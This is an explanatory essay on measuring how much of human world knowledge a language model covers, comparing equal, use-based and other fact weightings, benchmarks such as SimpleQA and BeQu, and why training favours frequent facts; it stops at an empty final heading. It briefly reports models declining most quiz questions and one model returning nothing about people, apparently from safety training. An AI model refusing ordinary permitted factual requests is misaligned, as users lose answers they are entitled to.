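# Weighting facts by frequency, use and importance when measuring a language model's world knowledge

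## Measuring coverage of a human world model

A human world model is what people know and assume about how the world is and how it works. It ranges from named facts, such as Marie Curie's birthplace, to expectations that hardly anyone would call facts, such as that a dropped cup falls or that a stranger on a bus does not want to hold your hand. The idea comes from psychology, where Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*). *AI and World Models* (2026) includes both physical and social facts in the "common ground", the part of their world models that two people must share before they can hold a conversation. *Acquiring and Modelling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (2022) puts the everyday portion alone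 at millions of basic facts that most people know, such as that a person is larger than a dog and that a shopper pays the bill after buying groceries.

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on very large amounts of it, and it picks up a good deal of this knowledge in the process. Its coverage of the human world model is the share of what people know that it can supply correctly. That share depends on how much weight each fact is given. A model that knows every capital city but few village churches could cover nearly all of geography if facts are weighted by importance, but very little if they all count equally.

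Coverage is a claim about behaviour, namely how much content a system can deliver, regardless of how the system holds it. Li and colleagues address the related question of whether a network's internal state represents the state of the world in a form that a simple function can extract. By their standard, a lookup table that plays back perfect tic-tac-toe positions has no model of the game, though it would get a full score on a coverage measure.

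### Items, and what it takes to know one

An item is one unit of knowledge that a measure counts, such as a single fact about a single entity. In a knowledge base, a structured database of facts, the usual unit is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, won award, Nobel Prize in Physics). Physical and social expectations do not divide so clearly into items, and unclear boundaries between items cause the most trouble when every item has equal weight.

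Here we measure parametric knowledge, which is what a model can answer from its parameters (the numbers set by training) without search or supplied documents. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction. A model with a search engine can answer far more, but its score then mixes what the model has captured with what the search engine has indexed.

Testing whether a model "knows" a fact requires a rule for what counts as knowing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use two rules in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They ask a model each question eight times and count it as passed when more than half of the gradable answers are right. A fact is encoded, meaning stored in the model, if the model passes at least one of two prompts that reproduce the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. The model knows the fact only if it passes all four plain questions about it,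 two asking for the object and two for the subject. The second rule tests recall, the ability to produce a stored fact when asked.

Their example is the fact that the rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. Such a fact can count as captured only under the lenient rule. Two teams could therefore agree on the items and how much each one matters, yet publish different coverage figures for the same model.

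### Why nobody has the full list

A coverage figure measures what fraction of the items on a list, called the inventory, are covered. There is no agreed inventory of the human world model.

Researchers who build knowledge bases were the first to face the problem of measuring coverage. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) defined completeness by comparison with a hypothetical ideal knowledge base that holds all the facts of the real world. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses the same comparison, dividing the number of statements a knowledge base holds by the number in the ideal one. This works for the member states of the United Nations, or for all the mountains above 1,000 metres in a given country. It doesn't work for hobbies, because it is unclear what counts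 as one. Albert Einstein played the violin, but going for a walk and eating chocolate may or may not also count as his hobbies. Razniewski and colleagues therefore keep to well-defined domains and exclude knowledge of motion, scent, rhythm and touch. That scope is sensible for a survey of databases, but it leaves out a good part of a human world model.

Limiting the list to what most people share does not help much either. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) starts from that definition but acknowledges that people's physical and social experiences vary too much in scale and kind for any abstract criterion to determine what belongs.

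Wikidata, the largest existing list of facts, is an incomplete standard for measuring coverage. Volunteers maintain it alongside Wikipedia, and it holds 113 million entities and 1.62 billion assertions, according to *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Galárraga and colleagues pointed out that in 2016 Wikidata recorded a father for only 2% of the people in it, and DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, listed 6 of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize in computing. Volunteers have since filled many gaps, but such lists also favour what somebody found worth recording, which is harder to fix. When researchers ask people what comes to mind about, say, lions, they typically find between 5% and 13% of the answers in knowledge bases built to hold common sense, according to Razniewski and colleagues.

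Benchmarks, the fixed question sets on which developers compare models, are far smaller still. Hu and colleagues say they suffer from "availability bias", a term borrowed from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, because a benchmark can reveal knowledge only on topics that its designer thought to include. To avoid this, they let the model supply the topics. They asked GPT-4o-mini for everything it could state as triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then asked about each new named entity in the answers, and kept repeating the process. This produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. In a sample of these entities, 63% were absent from Wikidata.

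Some of that surplus is invention, since a web search could verify only 74% of the sampled entities. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles from memory and found the same ambiguity. Wikipedia had entries for 56.7% of the subjects in a random sample from GPT-5-mini. Of the claims in those articles, the evidence supported 68.4%, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. The undecided claims could be obscure truths or plausible fabrications.

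These crawls show that existing lists are too short. But the crawls cannot supply the missing denominator, because a model's list leaves out whatever the model has never learned, and a coverage measure needs those items most. The lists also vary by model. The three models in Saeed and Razniewski's study started from the same seed but had only 7.3% of their subjects in common. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) also notes that the crawl by Hu and colleagues stopped at an arbitrary 100 million triples.

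Any coverage figure is relative to a chosen inventory, so readers should expect to see the inventory named beside the number.

### The formula

Suppose an inventory is in hand. Write k(i) = 1 if the model knows item i and k(i) = 0 if it does not, and let w(i) be the weight of the item, a number that states how much it counts. Weighted coverage is the sum of the weights of the items the model knows, divided by the sum of all the weights:

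C = Σ w(i)k(i) / Σ w(i)

Only the proportions between weights affect C, since doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator. C is the probability that the model knows an item drawn at random from the inventory, when each item's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight.

If all N items have the same weight, that weight cancels and the formula reduces to Σ k(i) / N, the share of items that the model knows. This is item-count coverage. It is still a weighting, although people often present it as unweighted, because it gives the birthplace of a minor footballer the same weight as the fact that fire burns.

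Leaving an item out of the inventory has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, because it adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the formula. Whoever draws up the inventory is therefore already assigning weights, even if they don't mean to.

### Head, torso and tail

The choice of weights matters because people use some facts far more often than others. Both mentions in text and requests for information roughly follow a power law, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to some power of its rank. In the simplest case, the tenth most popular item is mentioned or requested a tenth as often as the first, and the millionth a millionth as often.

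*Curious Rhythms* (Piccardi, Gerlach and West, 2023) shows how unevenly requests are spread across Wikipedia articles. It analyses four weeks of visits to English Wikipedia in March 2021, counting only page loads by human readers who arrived from other websites. Of 6.3 million articles, the 439,000 with at least 1,000 loads, about 7%, accounted for 83.8% of this traffic. Other languages show the same pattern. *Constructing a Common Ground* (2024) finds that the views articles received in their first month follow a power law in every Wikipedia edition it examines.

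Mentions are just as lopsided. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labelled the entities that English Wikipedia mentions to study how models learn from it. More than 1,000 hyperlinks point to each of about 13,000 entities. Some 3.2 million entities have ten or fewer, and nearly a million of those have exactly one.

Researchers divide such a distribution into a head of a few very frequent items, a torso of moderately frequent ones, and a tail of very many rare ones, but the cutoffs vary between studies. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranks entities by popularity and divides them so that each group accounts for a third of the total popularity. For film and television titles in the database IMDb, ranked by votes, the head is 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles. For DBpedia, where entities are ranked without traffic figures,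 the tail is 83%. In the LMEnt study, torso and tail together make up 99.7% of Wikipedia's entities. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026), which notes that the field has no widely accepted definition of a long-tail entity, counts Wikidata claims instead. Its head is the top fifth of entities, which hold four fifths of the claims, with a separate cutoff for each category. A statement that a model "fails on the tail" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the tail was defined.

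### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, and the bands follow no particular study. An inventory has 1,000 head facts, 100,000 torso facts and 10 million tail facts. A model knows 99% of the head, 90% of the torso and 20% of the tail. The three bands account for 60%, 30% and 10% of people's use of these facts.

| Band | Items | Share the model knows | Items the model knows | Share of all use | Use the model covers |
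|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1,000 | 99% | 990 | 60% | 59.4% |
| Torso | 100,000 | 90% | 90,000 | 30% | 27.0% |
| Tail | 10,000,000 | 20% | 2,000,000 | 10% | 2.0% |
| All | 10,101,000 | 20.7% | 2,090,990 | 100% | 88.4% |

The model covers about 21% of the inventory when every fact counts equally and about 88% when facts are weighted by use. The gap comes entirely from the weights, under which an average head fact has the same weight as 60,000 average tail facts.

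The two measures are also sensitive to different changes. If the model learns another 2 million tail facts, so that it knows 40% of them, coverage by count nearly doubles to 40.5%, while coverage by use rises only from 88.4% to 90.4%. If it instead forgets 500 of the head facts, coverage by count falls by less than 0.01 points, but coverage by use drops by 30 points, to 58.4%. A developer who tracked only coverage by count would miss this serious loss, but coverage by use alone would give little reason to work on the tail.

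Gaps in the inventory also affect the two measures unequally. If the list's compiler didn't know the tail facts and left them all out, coverage by count would rise from 21% to 90%, while coverage by use would rise from 88% to 96%. Coverage by count is far more sensitive to omissions because rare facts are the most likely to be missing from a list, and they make up nearly all of the facts.

The table assumes that all facts within a band are used equally, or at least that the model knows the more popular ones no better than the rest. If the model knows popular tail facts better than obscure ones, its true coverage by use is somewhat higher than 88.4%.

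The example also leaves "use" vague, and real data do not settle what it should mean. Sun and colleagues looked for a benchmark that either matched the distribution of users' interests or covered the world's knowledge evenly. They found neither, because the query logs of the major models and search engines were not public and even the largest knowledge bases had limited coverage of unpopular facts. Anyone who measures coverage has to choose a weight and then estimate it, and there are four candidates. Equal weights count every item in the inventory the same. A demand weight is proportional to how often people ask for the item. A need weight is proportional to how often people rely on the item in life, whether or not they ask or write about it. A stakes weight is proportional to the expected loss if the item is missing when a decision depends on it.

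## Counting every fact equally

Most knowledge tests weight facts equally by reporting the share of questions a model answers correctly. Test designers rarely argue for this choice, but there is a decent case for it. Nobody has to decide whether a fact about a vaccine matters more than one about a village, and anyone with the same list and the same answers will get the same score. Rare facts make up most of any long list, so a model that knows only capitals and film stars scores badly, whereas it could score well if facts were weighted by use.

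Reproducibility is the strongest argument for counting every fact equally. Weights based on use require query logs that few people can see, while anyone can download Wikidata and count its facts. Two teams will still get different results if they start from different lists or divide the same list into different items.

Equal weights reveal gaps in rare knowledge but hide those in common knowledge, such as the head facts lost in the invented example above.

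The claim that equal weights need no value judgement is much weaker. Although the tester doesn't have to rank facts by importance, somebody has to decide what counts as one fact, and that decision can change the result more than most rankings would.

### What counts as one fact

Suppose an inventory of facts contains 1,000 laws and principles of physics, along with a table of the populations of 50,000 villages in each of 60 years. Each cell of the table counts as one fact, so the table contributes three million facts, while Newton's law of gravitation contributes one. Suppose also that one model has learned all the physics but none of the populations, and another has memorised the table but learned no physics.

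| How the inventory divides the table | Items from the table | Items from physics | Coverage of the physics model | Coverage of the population model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item per village and year | 3,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03% | 99.97% |
| One item per village | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| One item for the whole table | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Each model's knowledge is the same in every row. Giving equal weight to facts at the finest division would not settle what to count as one fact, because physics can be divided more finely too. The law of gravitation determines the pull between every pair of bodies, such as the Earth and the Moon, at every moment. If each consequence counts as an item, the law yields far more items than the table. Measuring knowledge in bits would not settle the matter either, because the law fits on one line, while sixty years of census figures need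 more space however well they are compressed.

By convention, knowledge bases count each triple as one fact. Everyone then divides knowledge the same way, but the convention favours knowledge that comes in tables. It also requires a decision about which negative facts to count. For every prize that Marie Curie won, there are thousands that she did not win. Razniewski and colleagues call the set of true negative statements "quasi-infinite" and conclude that a knowledge base can hold only a few salient ones per subject, such as that Switzerland is not in the European Union or that Stephen Hawking never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Choosing them requires judging which negative facts matter, and equal weighting was supposed to avoid such judgements.

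Single sentences have the same problem. The philosopher Nick Treanor asks how many truths there are in the statement that one grain of sand lies so many millimetres from another (Treanor, 2012, *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*). There could be one, or three, since the statement also implies that each thing is a grain of sand, or five, if the existence of each grain is a further truth. Grammar is a poor guide to the number, because even a sentence with no "and" in it can contain several claims. Bertrand Russell's example was "Socrates is dead", which combines the claims that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs, though he adds that swigs are at least roughly similar in size.

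### Trivial truths

Treanor was replying to the view, held by many philosophers, that inquiry cannot aim at truth alone because most truths are not worth having. William Alston noted that people who wanted only to gather as many truths as possible could do no better than memorise telephone directories. Michael DePaul compared a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and passing thoughts. Most people would say that the theory is better to know. Philip Kitcher concluded in *The Advancement of Science* (1993) that truth is easy to get and that the goal of science is significant truth. He later argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that significance depends on human interests, including plain curiosity.

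If this is right, item-count coverage measures something nobody wants to measure. It rises by the same amount when a model learns a stranger's phone number as when it learns how stars form.

Treanor thinks the argument fails. It relies on the assumption that a sentence about grains of sand contains the same amount of truth as one about stars forming when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse. But someone who learns the sentence about stars also learns that stars form, that they form from clouds, and that these clouds consist of hydrogen. Preferring that sentence may just be preferring more truth, just as one would rather know that a man has a daughter and a son than know only about the daughter.

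The reply may rescue truth as the aim of inquiry, but it makes equal weights harder to defend. The two sentences should not count the same if the one about stars is worth more, whether because it is more significant or because it contains more truth. The second reason does not depend on anybody's interests. A fair count would need a measure of how much truth each sentence contains. Treanor does not supply one, and his *Truth and Epistemic Value* opens with a notebook entry in which Wittgenstein wonders how to find it. Valuing truth for its own sake does not require equal weights either. Pritchard's *Truth as a Fundamental Value* describes how truth could be a fundamental value without all truths being equally valuable.

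A better defence of counting trivia is that a coverage measure need not measure how much each fact is worth. Obscure facts can be used to gauge how much a model has retained from its training, and it even helps that no developer would bother to teach them deliberately. But the result then describes the model's capacity, and it would be a mistake to report it as the share of human knowledge that the model has captured.

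### Equal at which level?

Even if everyone agreed on the items, "equal" could mean giving the same weight to every statement, entity, subject or level of difficulty. Another invented inventory follows, in which familiar topics stand in for easy questions and obscure topics for hard ones.

| Group | Entities | Statements per entity | Total statements | Share the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
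| Famous places | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Villages | 990 | 10 | 9,900 | 10% |
| Basic scientific concepts | 10 | 50 | 500 | 90% |
| Specialist scientific concepts | 90 | 10 | 900 | 40% |

The model knows 2,700 of the 12,300 statements, or 22%. If every entity has the same weight, coverage drops to 14%, because nine in ten entities are villages. If places and science each account for half the score, coverage rises to 38%, because science makes up only 11% of the statements and the model is much better at it. If easy and hard statements each account for half, coverage is 51%. All four figures come from the same answers, and a developer could truthfully describe each as equal weighting.

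Published measures differ in the same way. The completeness of a knowledge base is normally a count of statements, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a benchmark of rare facts, averages a model's results over seven tiers. The weight given to each subject also matters. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers 42 topics in six domains. When it came out, the leading models in those domains came from three different labs. Which model is best overall therefore depends partly on how much law counts relative to medicine, for example.

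Equal weighting also doesn't determine how to score wrong answers. The same test uses an index from -100 to 100 that penalises errors but not blanks, so a model that gets as many questions wrong as right scores zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score at first, with 4.8. GPT-6 Astra leads a later ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with 44.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

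The selection of questions can also make a test harder. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. For each question, the question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*).

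This rule acts as a weight. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the four answers are independent, the question is kept with probability 1 − p⁴. That probability is 100% for a question the model never gets right, 34% for one it gets right 90% of the time, and 4% for one it gets right 99% of the time. If a model has a 99% chance of being right on four fifths of the facts in a field and a 20% chance on the rest, its accuracy over the whole field is 83%, but it would score about 31% on a test that follows this rule.

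Such a score is easy to misread. The Decoder (2024), a news site about AI, took SimpleQA's low scores as a sign of the models' overall abilities and later published a correction.

SimpleQA counts every question equally, so a topic gains weight with each question written about it. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, 2.7% of the test. To produce a cleaner version with 1,000 questions, they allowed only one question per source document, removed near-copies, and rebalanced the topics and answer types. They also dropped 809 questions because the source websites restrict how AI developers use their content. That policy may be considerate, but it gives a fact zero weight because of its publisher's settings.

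Haas and colleagues also made the test harder. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, and at the end they removed 73 questions that the leading models all got right. They tracked how each step affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Removing duplicates lowered the score slightly, from 55.1% to 54.4%, and removing the 73 easy questions lowered it from 58.4% to 55.6%.

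Duplicates can be given less weight instead of being deleted. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, do this when combining scores from many benchmarks, where a benchmark listed twice would otherwise count twice. They weight each benchmark by 1/ρ, where ρ is the sum of its similarities to every benchmark on the list, including itself, and each similarity ranges from 0 to 1. A benchmark unlike all the others has ρ = 1 and keeps its full weight, while two identical benchmarks that are unlike the rest each have ρ = 2 and get half the weight. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights, but 0.63 places under this scheme.

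Applying the rule to single questions would give the 119 Colombian questions a combined weight of little more than one question. But someone has to decide how similar two questions must be before they share weight, and a loose threshold would give most of geography the weight of only a handful of questions.

Top scores on SimpleQA Verified have risen quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in September 2025 with 55.3% of answers correct, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro three months later. *DeepSeek V4*, a summary of DeepSeek's technical report from April 2026, lists 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.3% for GPT-5.4.

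Some of these gaps may reflect models' willingness to guess more than their knowledge. According to the *SimpleQA Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Models now decline under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%, and Epoch AI has withdrawn the scores it measured before the change.

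### Asking for everything a model can state

SimpleQA covers only what its question writers thought to ask. GPTKB, the knowledge base from the crawl of GPT-4o-mini described earlier, has no preset questions. Version 1.5 contains 100 million triples about 6 million entities and cost over $10,000 to extract, according to *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026). The GPTKB prompt instructs the model to return an empty list for anything that is not a named entity, so the fact that dropped cups fall gets no weight.

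Researchers had checked GPTKB only by comparing small samples with web searches. Giordano and Razniewski built the BeQu benchmark, short for "Beyond Questions", to test models systematically while keeping the open-ended prompt. It starts from 10,000 random Wikipedia entities, each with an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata. A language model screens out ambiguous or uninformative entities. These filters exclude the most obscure part of Wikipedia.

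For each entity, Giordano and Razniewski assembled a reference corpus from the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and had a language model extract triples from it. They then gave the GPTKB prompt to the models under test and scored the answers for precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the corpus supports. Recall is the share of the reference statements that follow from what the model wrote. This is the information-retrieval sense of "recall", which differs from the ability to produce a stored fact when asked. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Another language model made these judgements and agreed with human raters in 83% of 200 sampled cases.

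In September and October 2026 they ran 20 models on 500 of the entities, five times each. The newest were of the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the GPT-6 models are absent. These are some of the results:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% | 0.370 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% | 0.370 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.8% | 26.9% | 0.356 |
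| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 24.5% | 0.345 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.5% | 24.6% | 0.296 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% | 0.160 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 6.7% | 0.117 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.7% | 5.6% | 0.086 |

No model reached a recall of 35%. Gemini 3 Flash came closest, but the corpus supported only 39.3% of its statements, contradicted just 4.1%, and was inconclusive on the rest. At the other extreme, GPT-5 Nano made few statements, most of them correct. Larger models generally did better. Among the ten open-weight models, whose developers publish their sizes, F1 correlated strongly with the logarithm of parameter count (r = 0.85).

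The first three models in the table are statistically indistinguishable by F1, but on SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 30 points ahead of GPT-5.4. Both tests are meant to measure knowledge held in a model's parameters, and both count their own items equally, so the difference between their results must come from which items they include and how models are asked for them.

BeQu also weights statements through the way it samples them. To keep the cost down, Giordano and Razniewski scored only 1,000 statements in each direction, drawing an entity at random and then one statement about it. With E entities, a statement about an entity that has n statements has a probability of 1/(E × n) of being chosen on each draw. A reference statement about a famous person with 200 statements thus has a tenth of the weight of one about a little-known railway branch line with 20. This weights entities equally,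 which stops a few heavily documented subjects from dominating the result.

A separate comparison used 100 entities from each of ten domains. GPT-5.4 had a higher F1 than DeepSeek V3.2 in eight of them, but DeepSeek was ahead on animals (0.367 against 0.340) and plants (0.301 against 0.273). DeepSeek would therefore score higher overall on an inventory made up mostly of species.

Popularity made less difference to recall than one might expect. Giordano and Razniewski split the entities by their number of Wikidata statements into a bottom group (62% of entities), a middle group (33%) and a top group (5%), and sampled 200 from each. GPT-5.4's recall was 34% in the bottom and middle groups and 47% in the top group. DeepSeek V3.2's was 35%, 37% and 47%, and Llama 4 Scout's was about 9% in all three. This experiment used a different judge, so its figures are not comparable with those in the table.

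GPT-5.4's average recall is about 35% when every entity has equal weight and 38% when every group does. The gap is small partly because the entry requirements excluded the rarest entities. Popular entities also tend to have longer reference lists, so a model has to state more facts about them to reach the same recall.

### What a low recall means

GPT-5.4 may know some of the 74% of facts that it did not recall. A person asked to say everything they know about Martin Luther King will leave out a great deal that they could confirm in a second. Several of BeQu's results suggest that models do the same. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, although its parameters were the same. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at low effort and for only 15 at high effort.

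GPT-5.4 gave empty lists for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 entities in any other domain. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training has made it less likely to give information about individuals. The format also affected recall, which fell from 24.6% with the standard prompt to 11.7% when GPT-5.4 had to use a fixed list of relations from Schema.org, a common vocabulary for web data.

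The corpus and the judge also distort the scores. Twenty web documents contain on average only 41% of the information in 200, so even a perfect score would cover only part of the information on the web about an entity. The judge is sometimes too literal. One model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but got no credit for the reference fact that it is a branch line. These problems affect absolute scores more than comparisons between models, since every model is scored with the same corpus and judge.

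Low recall shows that an open request gives a user few of the reference facts, but it sets only a loose lower limit on what the model knows. If GPT-5.4 could correctly answer direct questions about half of the facts it left out, it would know about 63% of all the reference facts, more than twice its measured recall. Finding the true figure would require following the open prompt with a direct question about each missing fact.

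## What language models know about rare facts

Language models know common facts better than rare ones, so weighting facts by frequency raises a model's measured coverage. The increase is larger when the model's knowledge drops more steeply as facts become rarer. It also matters whether a model fails on a rare fact because the fact is missing from its parameters or because the model has stored it but can't produce it when asked.

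### Early studies, 2022 to 2023

The basic findings come from models that developers have long since replaced. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents in the training text. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

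The counts were noisy. The researchers read a sample of 300 relevant documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the training text), and trained the model again. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had had many relevant documents but hardly changed on the others, most of which the original model had already got wrong.

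Counting documents requires access to the training text, which the developers of models such as GPT-3 keep private. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views instead. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions about Wikidata entities that vary widely in popularity, and covers 16 relations such as occupation and place of birth. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular. GPT-Neo, a far smaller model with 6 billion parameters, answered 15% of those correctly, so size helped very little on the rarest facts. Some correct answers were probably guesses, because models did well on questions about an entity's country at every level of popularity, and a name often suggests the country.

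Sun and colleagues asked 16 models 18,171 questions, divided equally among head, torso and tail entities, and told the models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident. GPT-4 answered 40.3% of the head questions correctly, 33.4% of the torso and 19.0% of the tail. The decline varied by subject. For films, accuracy fell slightly from 59.3% in the head to 55.0% in the torso, then sharply to 10.9% in the tail. For books, it was low throughout (22.8%, 24.3% and 16.9%). Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 answered only 46% correctly.

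Accuracy still depends on frequency. *Predictable Confabulations*, a 2026 paper on factual recall, reports that recall rises with both model size and topic frequency. But accuracy on rare facts has risen a great deal. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM to estimate how large a model would need to be to do well on questions with few relevant documents. They give a figure of one quadrillion parameters in their introduction and, in their analysis, more than a quintillion to match people on questions with fewer than 100 such documents. No developer has come near either size, yet by 2026 the best models could recall most of the facts researchers drew from little-visited Wikipedia pages. The extrapolation assumed that only size would change, but developers also changed the training text, the training methods and how long a model reasons before it answers.

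### Why training favours frequent facts

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in its training text. The loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all the text.

In a sentence that gives somebody's year of birth, a model that assigns equal probability to 100 different years has a loss of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, on the year. A model that has learned the year has a loss close to zero. If a fraction f of all tokens state this fact, learning it lowers the average loss by about 6.6 × f bits. Learning a fact that accounts for one token in a million therefore lowers the average loss a thousand times as much as learning one that accounts for one in a billion, regardless of how much either fact matters to people.

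Training also reinforces frequent facts more steadily. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain that the expected size of a fact's contribution to parameter updates is proportional to its frequency. A rare fact contributes only occasionally, and updates from other text can overwrite it between appearances.

Training thus weights each fact in proportion to how often the training text states it. This differs from weighting facts equally, by demand, by need or by stakes, and there is no reason to expect a model trained this way to do equally well under all four of those weightings.

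How facts are weighted would matter less if models could store unlimited knowledge. Experiments on invented biographies by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li suggest that a model stores about two bits of knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits. It also cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. In a toy experiment in *Too Big to Think* (2025), a network with 1,930 parameters ran out of room and could recite only 8.2% of a list of capital cities, while one with 6,220 parameters recited them all.

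### A threshold for being learned

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, worked out what a model with limited capacity should store to make its average loss as low as possible. They compare the problem to packing a knapsack, because each bit of capacity should go where it lowers that loss most.

A bit spent on a fact of frequency f lowers the loss by f. It doesn't matter how hard the fact is to guess, because a fact with more possible answers takes more bits to store but saves proportionally more loss. The alternative is to spend the bit on everything else in the text, such as grammar, style and more common facts. Suppose the loss on the rest of the text falls with capacity M as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. One more bit then lowers that loss by αA / M^(α+1). The model should store the fact only if f is larger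 than this, which gives a threshold frequency:

f(threshold) ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Facts below the frequency threshold are not worth storing, even partially, and the threshold falls as models grow, following a power law. In experiments with invented biographies, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.152, against a predicted 1.283. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

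They also showed that the cutoff can be abrupt. They mixed biographies of fictional people into ordinary web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters on the mixture. When biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the text, the model learned almost none of them, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only once the share passed about 30%. Longer training didn't help. At a share of 20%, the model saw each biography about 3,000 times and its accuracy was still near zero. Whether a model learns a fact therefore depends on how often the fact appears relative to everything else competing for the model's capacity, not on how many times the model has seen it.

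Gu and colleagues confirmed that a model can learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers removed half of the biographies, each remaining one came up more often, and the model learned 37% of the original facts. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to almost zero.

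In real text, different kinds of facts probably have different thresholds, which would blur the cutoff. Still, when Gu and colleagues tested three families of open models on PopQA, larger models could generally answer questions reliably about entities with fewer page views. The number of page views required fell roughly as a power law in model size.

Other studies have tracked how models learn and forget facts during training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that, from early in training, a fact's frequency predicts whether OLMo, an open model, recalls it, and that this link strengthens later. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that models acquire facts and then forget them. Its experiment repeatedly adjusts how many paraphrases of invented facts go into the training text so that the final model retains those facts.

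Extra training on a rare subject may not help much either. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), pretrained models received further training on documents about particular entities. The models showed little sign of learning about rare entities, and some were never learned by any model. In one run of 100 passes, factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though the loss, which training minimises, kept falling.

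### Seven tiers of obscurity

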